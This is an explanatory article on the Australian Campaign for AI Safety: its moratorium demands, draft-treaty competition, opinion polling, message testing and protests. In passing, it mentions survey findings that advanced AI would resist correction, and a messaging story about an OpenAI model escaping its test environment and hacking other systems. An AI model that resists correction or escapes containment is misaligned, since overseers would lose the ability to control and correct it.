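# Campaign for AI Safety: the Australian group that called for a halt to advanced AI

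## Founding the campaign and setting its demands

The Campaign for AI Safety is an Australian association founded in 2023 by Nik Samoylov, who runs a market research company. That year it asked governments to use laws and treaties to halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its supporters believe that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a loss from which humanity could not recover. They worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They want a legal moratorium on research and development that makes large AI systems more capable. Most of the record of the campaign's work comes from its own forum posts and newsletters, so many claims about it have no independent confirmation.

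The campaign began amid new AI releases and public calls to pause development. The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. *Experts demand time-out in AI race* (Braue, 2023) reported that more than 1,300 people, including Elon Musk, had signed it by 30 March. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligent machines for two decades, thought six months was far too short. He wrote that without an indefinite halt everyone on Earth would die. When a Fox News reporter read that line out at a White House briefing, the press secretary and several others in the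 room chuckled, according to *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023).

Samoylov wrote that the laughter showed how far public debate was from sensible caution. His post, *Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people had argued about dangerous AI since long before ChatGPT. It was up by 1 April 2023, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to it. He generally agreed with Yudkowsky and proposed a campaign to make the public aware of the risk. The campaign so far consisted of him and his wife. He wanted people who knew advertising, law, politics or accounting, and said he did not yet know how the campaign would run or which countries it would focus on.

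### Samoylov's case for a halt

His argument, pieced together from the post and his replies beneath it, was that work on new AI capabilities had to stop because nobody would soon solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. He thought only the law could make it stop. He wrote that "democracy does not work in darkness," and he believed lawmakers in a democracy would not act until the public understood the danger, so somebody had to explain it.

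Samoylov offered no evidence for the claim about alignment, and he was new to the subject: until a couple of weeks earlier he had thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was "just nonsense". His forecast has held up better than his basis for making it. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a later post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), points out that AI companies have never claimed to know how to control systems much smarter than people. Still, slow progress did not show that the problem was intractable, because so few people were working on it. By one estimate, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in early 2023, against perhaps 100,000 in machine learning as a whole. Those figures might be a reason to ask for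 a huge research programme before a halt, but Samoylov asked for both.

His argument that AI development should stop because the problem is unsolved needs more support than he gave it. It assumes that dangerous systems will arrive before a solution does, and he simply sided with Yudkowsky on that point. It also doesn't address what happens when a halt ends. Critics of the six-month letter argued that computer hardware would keep improving while research stood still, so laboratories could leap ahead when the ban lifted, and a sudden leap is harder to manage than steady progress. This objection doesn't apply to a halt that lasts as long as necessary, but a halt that collapses after five years makes the problem worse.

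Samoylov's argument about law was stronger. The Future of Life Institute had called on the laboratories to pause voluntarily, and no leading laboratory did. But an Australian statute could not bind companies in California, so his argument implies the need for a treaty, and the campaign was working on one within a month.

Official attitudes began to change soon after the laughter, prompted first by experts. By early June 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* (2023), the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had responded to a statement on extinction risk by saying that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". The Biden administration had called for research on existential risk from AGI. The Center, a US non-profit, had organised the statement and had an interest in its success, but this sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians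 listen only after voters do. Getting a government to look into a risk is much easier than getting it to shut down an industry, though, and Samoylov may well have been right that a prime minister would want voters behind him for a shutdown.

### The objections to campaigning in public

The LessWrong readers who answered him mostly shared his fear but doubted his plan. One told him to coordinate with the people already thinking about the problem, or risk the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each act alone, a harmful action goes ahead if even one of them wrongly thinks it will help. Suppose that ten people can each launch a harmful campaign, and that each independently has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging it helpful. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the campaign goes ahead about 65 per cent of the time.

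It is unclear how far the curse applied to a couple with a website, since it is strongest when nobody has yet taken the step and nobody can undo it. The extinction argument had already reached the White House press room by 1 April, so Samoylov was not the first to make it public. He could still have argued it badly, which worried another commenter, who thought ordinary political campaigning would set off people's least thoughtful reactions and saw little point in seeking attention without a clear message. Someone else found it odd that the website carried no names.

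Samoylov thanked his critics and promised to consult. He also wrote that he held a "firm opinion" that nobody would solve alignment any time soon, and that the best course was to shut down progress on capabilities indefinitely. One commenter replied sharply that Musk had produced OpenAI because he was determined to act before talking to anyone, and that Samoylov should not let a firm opinion lead him to do the same. The example was weak, since another commenter pointed to records of a dinner, months before OpenAI's creation, at which Musk and several AI researchers had discussed the idea.

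The campaign's early demand that small groups of AI researchers must not make the critical decisions about safety also met some disagreement. One commenter agreed up to a point but preferred researchers to politicians, who the commenter thought would probably be "clueless" and care more about appearance than substance. The commenter also asked how a government funding alignment research would keep the money from people who merely relabelled their existing work. Samoylov answered neither point in detail, saying only that nothing short of law would be enough and that politics would inevitably be involved. A complete halt would require less technical judgement from politicians than a licensing scheme, but they would still have to define what they were halting, and the campaign soon had trouble doing this itself.

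Not everybody was wary. One reader of the founding post wanted an organisation whose only goal was a global moratorium. *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage*, written for the EA Forum that spring, argued for seeking as much press as possible because media attention is hard to keep and the reward for keeping it could be large.

The argument resumed in May 2023, when Yanni Kyriacos, a supporter, reposted a campaign newsletter on the EA Forum and added that the question of whether anyone should do mass outreach was "over", since it was already happening. One reader called this hostile and saw a decent chance that campaigners would accidentally do significant harm to later efforts, because policy and advocacy are complicated. The same reader had spoken to Samoylov and liked some of his work, particularly his tests of which arguments persuade people. An advocate of a pause replied that humanity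 had perhaps "a few months" left to secure one if it wanted a 90 per cent chance of survival, and that hesitation could be lethal. No government imposed a pause in the months that followed. On LessWrong, where the newsletter also appeared, a commenter rightly objected that people who have started something can stop, and that whether it was a good idea still matters to anyone deciding whether to put more money and effort into it.

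Gabriel Alfour, in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that experts were wrong to warn that early campaigners would spoil things for later ones. Many of these experts had told his colleagues at ControlAI that politicians would not tolerate talk of extinction or binding regulation. ControlAI then briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour is defending his own strategy, and supporting a campaign is not the same as passing a law, but lawmakers were evidently willing to listen. ControlAI credits the support partly to thousands of messages from members of the public, which is roughly the mechanism Samoylov had in mind. Opinion among specialists has moved less. A commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, a later LessWrong post, judged that the field was "still unconvinced" about involving the public.

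### What the campaign demanded

Proposals to stop AI development differ in how long they would last and what they would cover. The Future of Life Institute's pause had an end date and covered only the training of models beyond GPT-4. An indefinite moratorium stops a whole line of research until some condition is met, which might take decades. A ban on particular dangerous systems, such as machines that far surpass human intelligence, lets other AI research continue. Even the people involved apply these labels loosely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described a 2025 open letter with 50,000 signatures as a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another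 warning about superintelligence*.

Samoylov's campaign asked for an indefinite moratorium almost from the start. The founding post was a little softer, calling for radically slowing capabilities down and for laws to hold things together for as long as possible, but by the time he replied to the comments he wanted progress shut down indefinitely. In June 2023 the campaign paid for an article on Above the Law, a US legal news site. *Advancing AI Safety* (2023) argued that advances in AI "must be indefinitely stopped" by prohibiting research on general AI capabilities and by surveillance and cuts in the manufacture of certain computer chips. The chip controls matter because they would limit how much hardware had built up by the time a ban ended.

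The Campaign for AI Safety welcomed official action on AI but kept calling for a moratorium. When Sunak promised to look into existential risk, it congratulated the people responsible and added, "let's go all the way to a moratorium!" In July, after the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting on AI, Samoylov called that a great start but asked for a moratorium on AGI development and "not 'responsible AGI'". A moratorium on AGI development would cover less than one on all general capability research. Nothing suggests that he meant to narrow the demand, and a newsletter need not be as precise as a legal text, but a legislator would have needed to know which moratorium he wanted.

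The campaign set out its formal demands in *Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity*, a policy document that volunteers helped write for Australian and US policy-makers. The title sounds much milder than the advertisement. Updating the document was still on the campaign's to-do list later in 2023 (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023).

The most precise account of the halt that the campaign had in mind comes from a brief for students. In *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), which went up on LessWrong on 28 April, the campaign asked for a draft treaty that would:

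- shut down large clusters of GPUs and TPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train the most powerful models;
- prohibit the training of any model, or combination of models, with more than 500 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
- prohibit the use of quantum computers in any activity related to AI;
- impose a general moratorium on large-scale research and development of AI capabilities;
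- have states make it a crime to develop AGI or artificial superintelligence;
- set up an international body to oversee the treaty, with effective means of enforcing it.

The brief included a ban on particular systems within a general moratorium. The treaty was to last until there was universal agreement that resuming the work was safe and ethical. Read literally, this would let any party block the work from resuming. The campaign also promoted a UK Parliament petition, *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, which set a much lower bar by asking for a halt only until safety research "catches up".

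The parameter limit shows how hard it is to write such a law. A commenter observed that the limit of 500 million was below the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The limit would have covered many systems that nobody considered dangerous. Parameter count is also a crude measure, since a small model with plenty of good training data can outperform a bigger one. Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, on which the brief drew, does not mention quantum computers. The reply was that the list was inspired by the essay but did not reproduce it.

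### The treaty competition

The competition was open to students of law, philosophy and other relevant disciplines anywhere in the world. According to *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities*, entrants had to submit a draft in English of no more than ten pages by 15 July 2023, with results due on 1 August. The prizes were 4,000 Australian dollars for first place, 1,000 for second and 500 for third, a large outlay for a group with about $2,000 in its account that May. Entrants gave up their copyright so that the campaign could publish the drafts.

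Judges were to score each draft on clarity, legality, effectiveness and comprehensiveness. Legality and effectiveness are odd criteria for a student paper. The campaign defined legality as being legally binding, but no draft is binding until states ratify it, so judges could only assess whether the wording would bind a state that signed. Effectiveness depends on whether governments could detect and stop a secret training run, which is hard to show in ten pages. Yudkowsky had said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but the campaign left students to find "effective mechanisms" themselves.

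The campaign recruited six judges, all from law or from research on law and technology. Four held posts at Australian universities: John Zeleznikow at La Trobe, Neville Rochow at Adelaide, Guzyal Hill at Charles Darwin and José-Miguel Bello Villarino at Sydney. Udomo Ali was a lawyer and researcher at the University of Benin in Nigeria, and Raymond Sun was a technology lawyer at the firm Herbert Smith Freehills. The panel could judge whether a treaty was well made, but whether a cap on parameters would restrain anyone is more a question for engineers.

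In late June, Jolyn Khoo and Samoylov (2023) reported in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* that the campaign had advertised for entrants on Instagram and in the newsletter of the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, and was collecting participants' questions on a public page. It received 43 entries, more than it had expected, and the results came late. By early August the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) had posted the submissions online while the judges finished scoring. First prize went to Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee, second to Ketan Aggarwal and third to Kanishk Kumar Singh.

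Australian campaigners have since made demands that are easier to grant. In September 2025, the Australian branch of PauseAI, a separate international protest movement, petitioned the House of Representatives to require every future frontier system to pass rigorous independent safety evaluations. Companies could still release new systems that passed. The petition also asked the House to press for a treaty pausing frontier development until global safety mechanisms are in place. Ending that pause would not require universal agreement.

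## Measuring public opinion and testing messages

Samoylov expected lawmakers to act on AI only once voters understood the danger, so his campaign needed to know what voters already thought and what might change their minds. In 2023 Samoylov, a market researcher, used opinion polling, which tries to record people's views without influencing them, and message testing, which shows people different wordings or arguments to see which persuade them.

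### The Roy Morgan poll of August 2023

The campaign's best evidence about public opinion came from a poll it commissioned from Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) describes a text-message survey of 1,481 people aged 16 and over, conducted from 9 to 11 August. Half of them had to agree or disagree that "Overall, artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems than it solves", and the other half that it "solves more problems than it creates". Everyone then explained their answer in their own words. A final question asked whether they believed that AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades".

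Pollsters call the first question a split-half question, and it is meant to offset people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 52 per cent of people think AI creates more problems, 38 per cent think it solves more, and 10 per cent agree with any statement. The negative wording alone would show 62 per cent thinking AI creates more problems, and the positive wording alone would show 52. Averaging the two gives 57, which divides the 10 per cent who agree with anything equally between the two views.

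The actual result was also 57 per cent, against 43 per cent who thought AI solved more problems than it created. Twenty per cent said AI presented a risk of extinction within two decades, and 80 per cent said it did not. The published results have no neutral category, so readers cannot distinguish people with firm views from those who picked a side without a strong opinion. Of the 1,481 people who replied, 903, or 61 per cent, took the negative view. Roy Morgan then weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the population, which lowered the figure by four points, more than the sampling error of about two and a half points.

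Women were gloomier than men on the first question (62 per cent against 52), and people over 50 were gloomier than people under 35 (about 65 against 51). Regional Australians were five points gloomier than people in the capital cities, a gap about as large as its sampling error. The groups differed less on extinction, though 25 per cent of people aged 50 to 64 saw a risk. Answers on extinction varied most with people's general view of AI. Among those who thought it created more problems, 28 per cent saw a risk of extinction, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

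Samoylov said in Roy Morgan's release that the poll suggested people wanted government regulation, and that the government had no time to delay regulation or a ban on dangerous AI. But none of the poll's questions were about regulation, a pause or a treaty. The open-ended answers gave him some support. People who thought AI created more problems mentioned the need for regulation more often than anything except job losses. The release doesn't include the number who did so, and wanting rules for a technology is very different from wanting to stop it. One respondent compared AI to nuclear technology, guns and knives, saying the problem is how people use and regulate it, which is an argument for licensing.

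The extinction figure is easier to misread. The Campaign for AI Safety's newsletter said that every fifth Australian "anticipates the risk of human extinction from AI within two decades". The question asked only whether there was a risk, so the result doesn't show that a fifth of Australians expect extinction. Two people who both put the chance at one in a thousand could answer differently if one of them thought that too small to count. The 20 per cent therefore partly measures how people use the word "risk". This question also had no reversed version to offset the tendency to agree.

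The Campaign for AI Safety reported that Startup Daily, Women's Agenda and a few trade publications covered the poll and that Sky News mentioned it.

### What later surveys found

Roy Morgan asked 3,543 people aged 18 and over the same questions again from 2 to 4 October 2025. Its report *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 65 per cent held that view, up eight points, and 25 per cent saw a risk of extinction, up five points.

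Could the rise from 20 to 25 per cent be an accident of who happened to reply? For two simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,481 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 3,543) ≈ 0.0127,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 2.5 points either way, so the true rise was probably between 2.5 and 7.5 points. Weighting widens that margin, but it would have to quadruple the variance before chance alone became a plausible explanation. The change in the age base matters even less. People aged 16 and 17 make up roughly 3 per cent of Australians over 15, so even if every one of them had said no in 2023, leaving them out would have lifted that year's figure only to about 20.6 per cent.

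The state figures are much less reliable. Tasmania went from the state most worried about extinction in 2023, at 37 per cent, to the least worried in 2025, at 15 per cent. About 2 per cent of Australians live in Tasmania, so a proportionate sample in 2023 would have included about 30 Tasmanians, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

People's reasons changed too. In 2023 job losses were the most common complaint among those who thought AI created more problems. By 2025, Roy Morgan found, jobs had slipped to fifth, at 14 per cent, behind the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20), inaccuracy (19), environmental harm (18) and misinformation (17). Extinction was not among the top five. The company also asked a new question, whether AI created more problems "for you personally", and 61 per cent said that it did. (A quotation from the chief executive in the same release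 gives 69 per cent, apparently by mistake.)

Other surveys used different questions, so their results can't be compared directly with Roy Morgan's. Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 Australian adults online and adjusted the results to match the census. About one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction in the next 50 years. Roy Morgan's figure six months earlier was 20 per cent, but the difference doesn't establish that fear had risen. The Queensland question covered 50 years rather than 20, which should raise the figure, but "moderately likely" is a stronger claim than Roy Morgan's "presents a risk", which should lower it. A scale of likelihoods also encourages middle answers, which a yes-or-no question doesn't offer.

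The Queensland survey also provides a check on the 57 per cent figure from 2023. When respondents could stay neutral, about four in ten expected AI to be a net good and about four in ten a net harm, so the pessimistic majority in 2023 may have been partly due to the forced choice. On policy, the survey gave campaigners more useful results than the campaign's own poll had. Nine in ten respondents wanted a national body to regulate AI, and the most popular priority for government was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Yet more people supported the development of AI than opposed it, by four in ten to three in ten, which does not help the case for a halt. An effective altruism fund paid for the survey, and one early reader was mildly worried that its questions had led people to express more concern than they felt.

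Lyons-Jones, who oversees the annual poll of the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, reported in 2026 that 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points since 2024, while 34 per cent thought the reverse. The poll is independent of the campaign and moved in the same direction as Roy Morgan's, so it is fairly safe to conclude that worry has grown, though the level measured depends on the question.

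The 2023 poll question that came closest to asking directly about support for a halt came from Britain. In late October the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) shared a poll by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov in which 60 per cent of the British public backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. That is closer to what Samoylov wanted than anything in the Roy Morgan poll, but such AI did not yet exist, so the ban would not have required people to give up a product they were using.

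The campaign also ran smaller surveys abroad. On 27 and 28 August 2023, it ran the second wave of its American survey tracking perceptions of existential risk. The campaign said that overall concern had held steady, while more people seemed to agree that advanced AI would resist correction and that AGI would arrive soon. It also surveyed perceptions of AI in Taiwan, but offered those results only to paying subscribers. That may have been a sensible way for a poor organisation to raise money, but it meant most of the public couldn't see the results.

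### Testing phrases, narratives and billboards

In a spring 2023 newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety announced that Samoylov was spending the month testing messages for a handbook he wanted to produce on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium. This partly involved testing short narratives on survey respondents to find those that "can convince people of the need of such moratorium". Supporters could submit their own narratives. The campaign also tested billboards on survey respondents and published the results.

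The clearest surviving results concern the phrase "God-like AI". An early test found that it was poorly received, especially by older people, so the campaign tested alternatives for agreeableness (roughly, whether people accepted a phrase) and concern (whether it worried them). The Campaign for AI Safety reported that no phrase with a similar meaning beat "godlike AI" on both measures. "Superintelligent AI species" and "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" were more agreeable but less worrying, while "killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" were more worrying but less agreeable. The campaign decided that "godlike AI" would do as a working term, particularly for younger audiences.

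The trade-off is believable, since a phrase that frightens people also gives them a reason to think the speaker is exaggerating. The finer results are harder to believe. The campaign reported that "godlike AI" outperformed "God-like AI", but its newsletter gave no scores or sample sizes. If 500 people had seen each spelling, a gap of up to six points could easily have been chance. The capital G might have put off religious readers, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Comparing many phrases also makes it more likely that some pair will differ by chance.

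Even a solid result of this kind would be weak evidence of lasting persuasion. People can find a phrase worrying in a survey without changing their minds about a moratorium, and they may forget the phrase within hours.

### Was it manipulation?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, attacked this work in two long articles in October 2023. *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a summary in the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, says she accused the Campaign for AI Safety and another group, the Existential Risk Observatory, of testing narratives to manipulate public opinion. They tailored messages by age, gender and politics. For instance, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. She said the aim was to push a fringe idea into the mainstream and create enough urgency to win severe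 restrictions, including surveillance and criminal penalties for AI research.

The Campaign for AI Safety wrote in a short reply that Weiss-Blatt had produced an "exposé" by "cherry-picking screenshots" from its website to support a contrived story. It added that thanks to her more people now knew about its work, "even if ill-informed". It did not identify a misleading screenshot or supply the context that she had supposedly left out.

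Weiss-Blatt was largely right on the facts. The campaign had told its supporters that it was looking for narratives to convince people to support a moratorium, and its policy proposals included surveillance and criminal law. A fuller set of screenshots would not have changed that. But the campaign had published much of the material itself, so it is a poor example of a hidden agenda.

Her wider argument fits the campaign less well. In *2023*, a review of the year for Techdirt, she described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" on which effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014. The review does not mention the Campaign for AI Safety, which had very little money.

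Whether message testing is manipulation depends on what the tester does with the results. Health departments test anti-smoking slogans, and few people mind, because the slogans are true and the departments believe them. Samoylov sincerely thought that AI was dangerous and likely to become superintelligent, so choosing different words for different audiences deceived nobody about his views. The risk critics should worry about is that these tests measure how much a message alarms or persuades people, which is no evidence that it is true. A campaigner who keeps choosing the highest-scoring messages can end up making claims far from the evidence without ever deliberately lying. The campaign chose a milder term than "killer AI", even though "killer AI" scored higher on concern.

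In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He compared them to oil companies that had spread fear of nuclear power, which in his view led to millions of early deaths from dirtier energy. The campaign does fairly well by that standard, because it kept talking about extinction when other complaints were more popular. But it was not entirely consistent. In the Roy Morgan release, Samoylov put job security first and extinction later, then asked for a ban on dangerous AI, which would not obviously reduce unemployment.

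### Extinction or nearer harms

A larger American test in 2025 suggests that extinction was not the right topic for recruiting the public, though nobody had good evidence on this in 2023. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

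The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a given message three or four times on average, alongside different messages. A message that people picked as best and worst equally often scored around zero. Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with rating scales, which is that people give high marks to nearly everything.

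Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says that it did worst "across all demographics", but this overstates the result. It ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

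The design ranks messages against each other but does not measure how many people each would persuade. If all 18 could persuade a tenth of readers to sign a petition, one would still come last. It also relies on respondents' own statements about what would make them act. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd message about an AI therapist dragged down the whole mental health theme. Still, the campaign's own data gave it a strong hint that existential risk was a weak message for most people. The theme did badly among most groups in a fair-sized sample, and the Roy Morgan respondents of 2023 had volunteered jobs as their main complaint.

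For a group that wanted a moratorium, though, the most popular message was not necessarily the most useful. Somebody who fears for their job may want retraining or a tax on automation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit it might produce only age limits on chatbots. None of these measures would stop AI development. The extinction argument recruits fewer people, but it supports a halt more directly.

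Talking about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about other risks, either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. The post still advises against opening with extinction to get the public to act, though it accepts that ControlAI had used the extinction message successfully with parliamentarians.

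More recent research suggests leaving the argument about future catastrophes until later in the message. In July and August 2026 the American firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen, with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only after that turned to future catastrophes. However, Engagious was testing support for safety guardrails, and it is much harder to win support for a moratorium.

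## Protesting and advertising on a small budget

The Campaign for AI Safety encouraged its readers to join street protests, nearly all of which PauseAI organised. It also bought a few radio and billboard advertisements.

### The campaign and PauseAI

PauseAI, which wants a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems, called itself a new movement in June 2023. It chose the dates and places of its protests, wrote the press releases and set the demands. The campaign passed these details on to its newsletter readers. The surviving newsletters record no protest that the campaign organised in its own name, and they don't mention Samoylov attending one.

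Readers could easily have mistaken the Campaign for AI Safety and PauseAI for one group. When the campaign reported on a protest in Melbourne that June, it referred readers to PauseAI's press release for "our demands for government intervention". In its notice for the same protest, PauseAI directed volunteers to its own chat server and to AGI Moratorium HQ, an online chat group that the campaign had promoted in May, when the group had just over 160 members. So the two organisations shared supporters and a meeting place, and the Melbourne protest was the closest the campaign came to joining a protest rather than advertising it. But PauseAI's proposed pause covered less than Samoylov's indefinite moratorium.

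### The Melbourne protest of June 2023

Michael Huang organised a protest outside the Melbourne Convention and Exhibition Centre on Friday 16 June 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke there. In its notice, PauseAI (2023) asked people to bring signs and flyers and stand at the main entrance from 1.30 to 3 pm, while the audience arrived for a 2 pm event, and again from 4.30, when the audience was due to leave. Taking part was free, and PauseAI mentioned that Startup Victoria, a group for new businesses, offered free membership tickets, which presumably would have let protesters in to hear the talk.

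The protesters wanted the Australian government to lead in pausing the development of more powerful and dangerous AI, and to make a pause a priority at the AI safety summit that Britain was planning for later that year. Their press release was partly a reply to OpenAI, which had argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence" because the cost of building it falls every year, so stopping everyone would take something like global surveillance. The protesters answered that technology development is not inevitable and that the public had never been consulted. This answers a claim about inevitability better than it answers OpenAI's claim about difficulty. Samoylov's campaign accepted that a halt would require surveillance of this kind and called for it.

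The release also relied on a survey in which AI safety researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction ranged from 2 to 98 per cent and averaged 30. People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to go into safety research, so the average is probably higher than AI researchers in general would have given. PauseAI did at least print the range, which shows how little the experts agreed.

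The exact turnout is unknown. The campaign's newsletter called the protest "powerful" and reported that "several activists" attended, but no press report of it has come to light. BBC News had covered PauseAI's protest outside another Altman talk, at University College London, a month earlier. The activity log of PauseAI Australia, the movement's national branch, lists the Melbourne protest under February 2023, four months before it took place.

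### Protests abroad

PauseAI usually protested at places connected with the people it hoped to influence. In Brussels it gathered outside Microsoft's lobbying office with a placard reading "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all", and the Campaign for AI Safety was pleased that Politico Pro covered it. On 29 June PauseAI volunteers were due to gather outside the British government's Office for AI in London to press Rishi Sunak for a pause. On 13 and 18 July they gathered at the Foreign Office in London, because they wanted the United Nations Security Council to halt the largest training runs and Britain held the Council's presidency that month. In August they gave speeches and handed out flyers to residents at a protest in The Hague.

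The San Francisco protest of 29 September had a narrower aim. Holly Elmore, an AI safety advocate, led it outside an office of Meta, which was publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of its AI models. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it. The protesters objected that nobody can recall weights once they are public. A pause would not undo such a release, so the protest fitted awkwardly with the campaign's main demand, but it concerned something a company was doing at the time.

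The largest effort was an international day of protest on 21 October. In September the Campaign for AI Safety told readers to expect protests in San Francisco, London, Jerusalem, Brussels and The Hague, and in Italy and Germany. The final announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, listed seven places in six countries, dropping four of the earlier ones and adding Boston, Ottawa, Copenhagen and Melbourne. The campaign celebrated the day in its next newsletter but did not mention Melbourne, and PauseAI Australia's log has no entry for it, so it is unclear whether anybody turned up there. In the same newsletter, the campaign invited readers to the next protest, on 1 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where the British summit was about to open.

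The October announcement argued that protesting in person is "not fungible with money or intellectual support", because people instinctively grasp the concern a crowd shows. This ought to appeal to a poor organisation, and it has some merit, since donors can't buy a sincere crowd and organisers need very little money to gather one. But the argument depends on a crowd turning up. If only a few people stand outside a convention centre, passers-by may conclude that hardly anyone is worried.

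### Radio in Cairns

The campaign's first known radio advertisement ran in May 2023 on Star 102.7 FM and 4CA 846 AM, two stations in Cairns, in the far north of Queensland. Samoylov called it a test and asked newsletter readers whether it was any good. He had already noticed that people who tuned in halfway through would not know what the advertisement was about, so it needed to say "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in several places.

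He did not explain why he chose Cairns. A regional station is cheaper than one in Sydney or Melbourne, which may be the whole reason. It is a sensible place to find out whether a recording makes sense on air, but a very poor one for finding out whether it changes minds. Suppose that a fifth of the city heard the advertisement and that it persuaded one listener in fifty that AI could cause extinction. Opinion in Cairns would move by 0.4 percentage points. To detect that by comparing Cairns with a similar town, where about 20 per cent of people already held the belief, a pollster would need roughly

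2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.004² ≈ 157,000

respondents in each place. (The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real effect.) That is about as many people as live in Cairns. A much more persuasive advertisement would be easier to detect, but most advertisements are not that persuasive, and there is no sign that the campaign surveyed the city at all.

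Samoylov said the advertisement would not be the last. The campaign was looking for radio stations in late June, and in early August it told readers that "targeted billboards and audio ads" would return in the coming months. The billboards came back, but no second radio advertisement is on record.

### Billboards in San Francisco and London

In early June 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety put up new billboards in San Francisco, with wording and designs by a volunteer, Dee Kathuria. The group said it was focusing only on that city for now and asked for donations to reach others. It didn't say why it chose San Francisco first, how many billboards there were or what they cost. The city's obvious attraction is that OpenAI and many of its employees are there. But Samoylov's plan depended on voters, and billboards in San Francisco reach only a tiny share of American voters and none in Australia.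 They make more sense as an attempt to trouble the consciences of people who build AI, or to get a photograph into the news.

Anyone advertising in San Francisco also had to compete for attention. That October, Har and Daley (2023) reported in *San Francisco is launching a $4 million ad campaign* that business leaders planned to put up billboards and advertisements across the city about its virtues. Their budget was more than 1,900 times the balance in the Campaign for AI Safety's account that May. A small advertiser can still get onto a street, since companies sell time on digital billboards in slots of a few seconds, but it can't easily afford to show the same person its message repeatedly.

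The choice of London is easier to explain, because governments and AI companies were about to meet at Bletchley Park. The campaign had been asking for donations towards advertising there since September. In late October it was running what it called a "small-scale billboard campaign", which asked for a pause on AI scaling, the practice of making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. The timing was good because journalists and officials were already thinking about AI that week.

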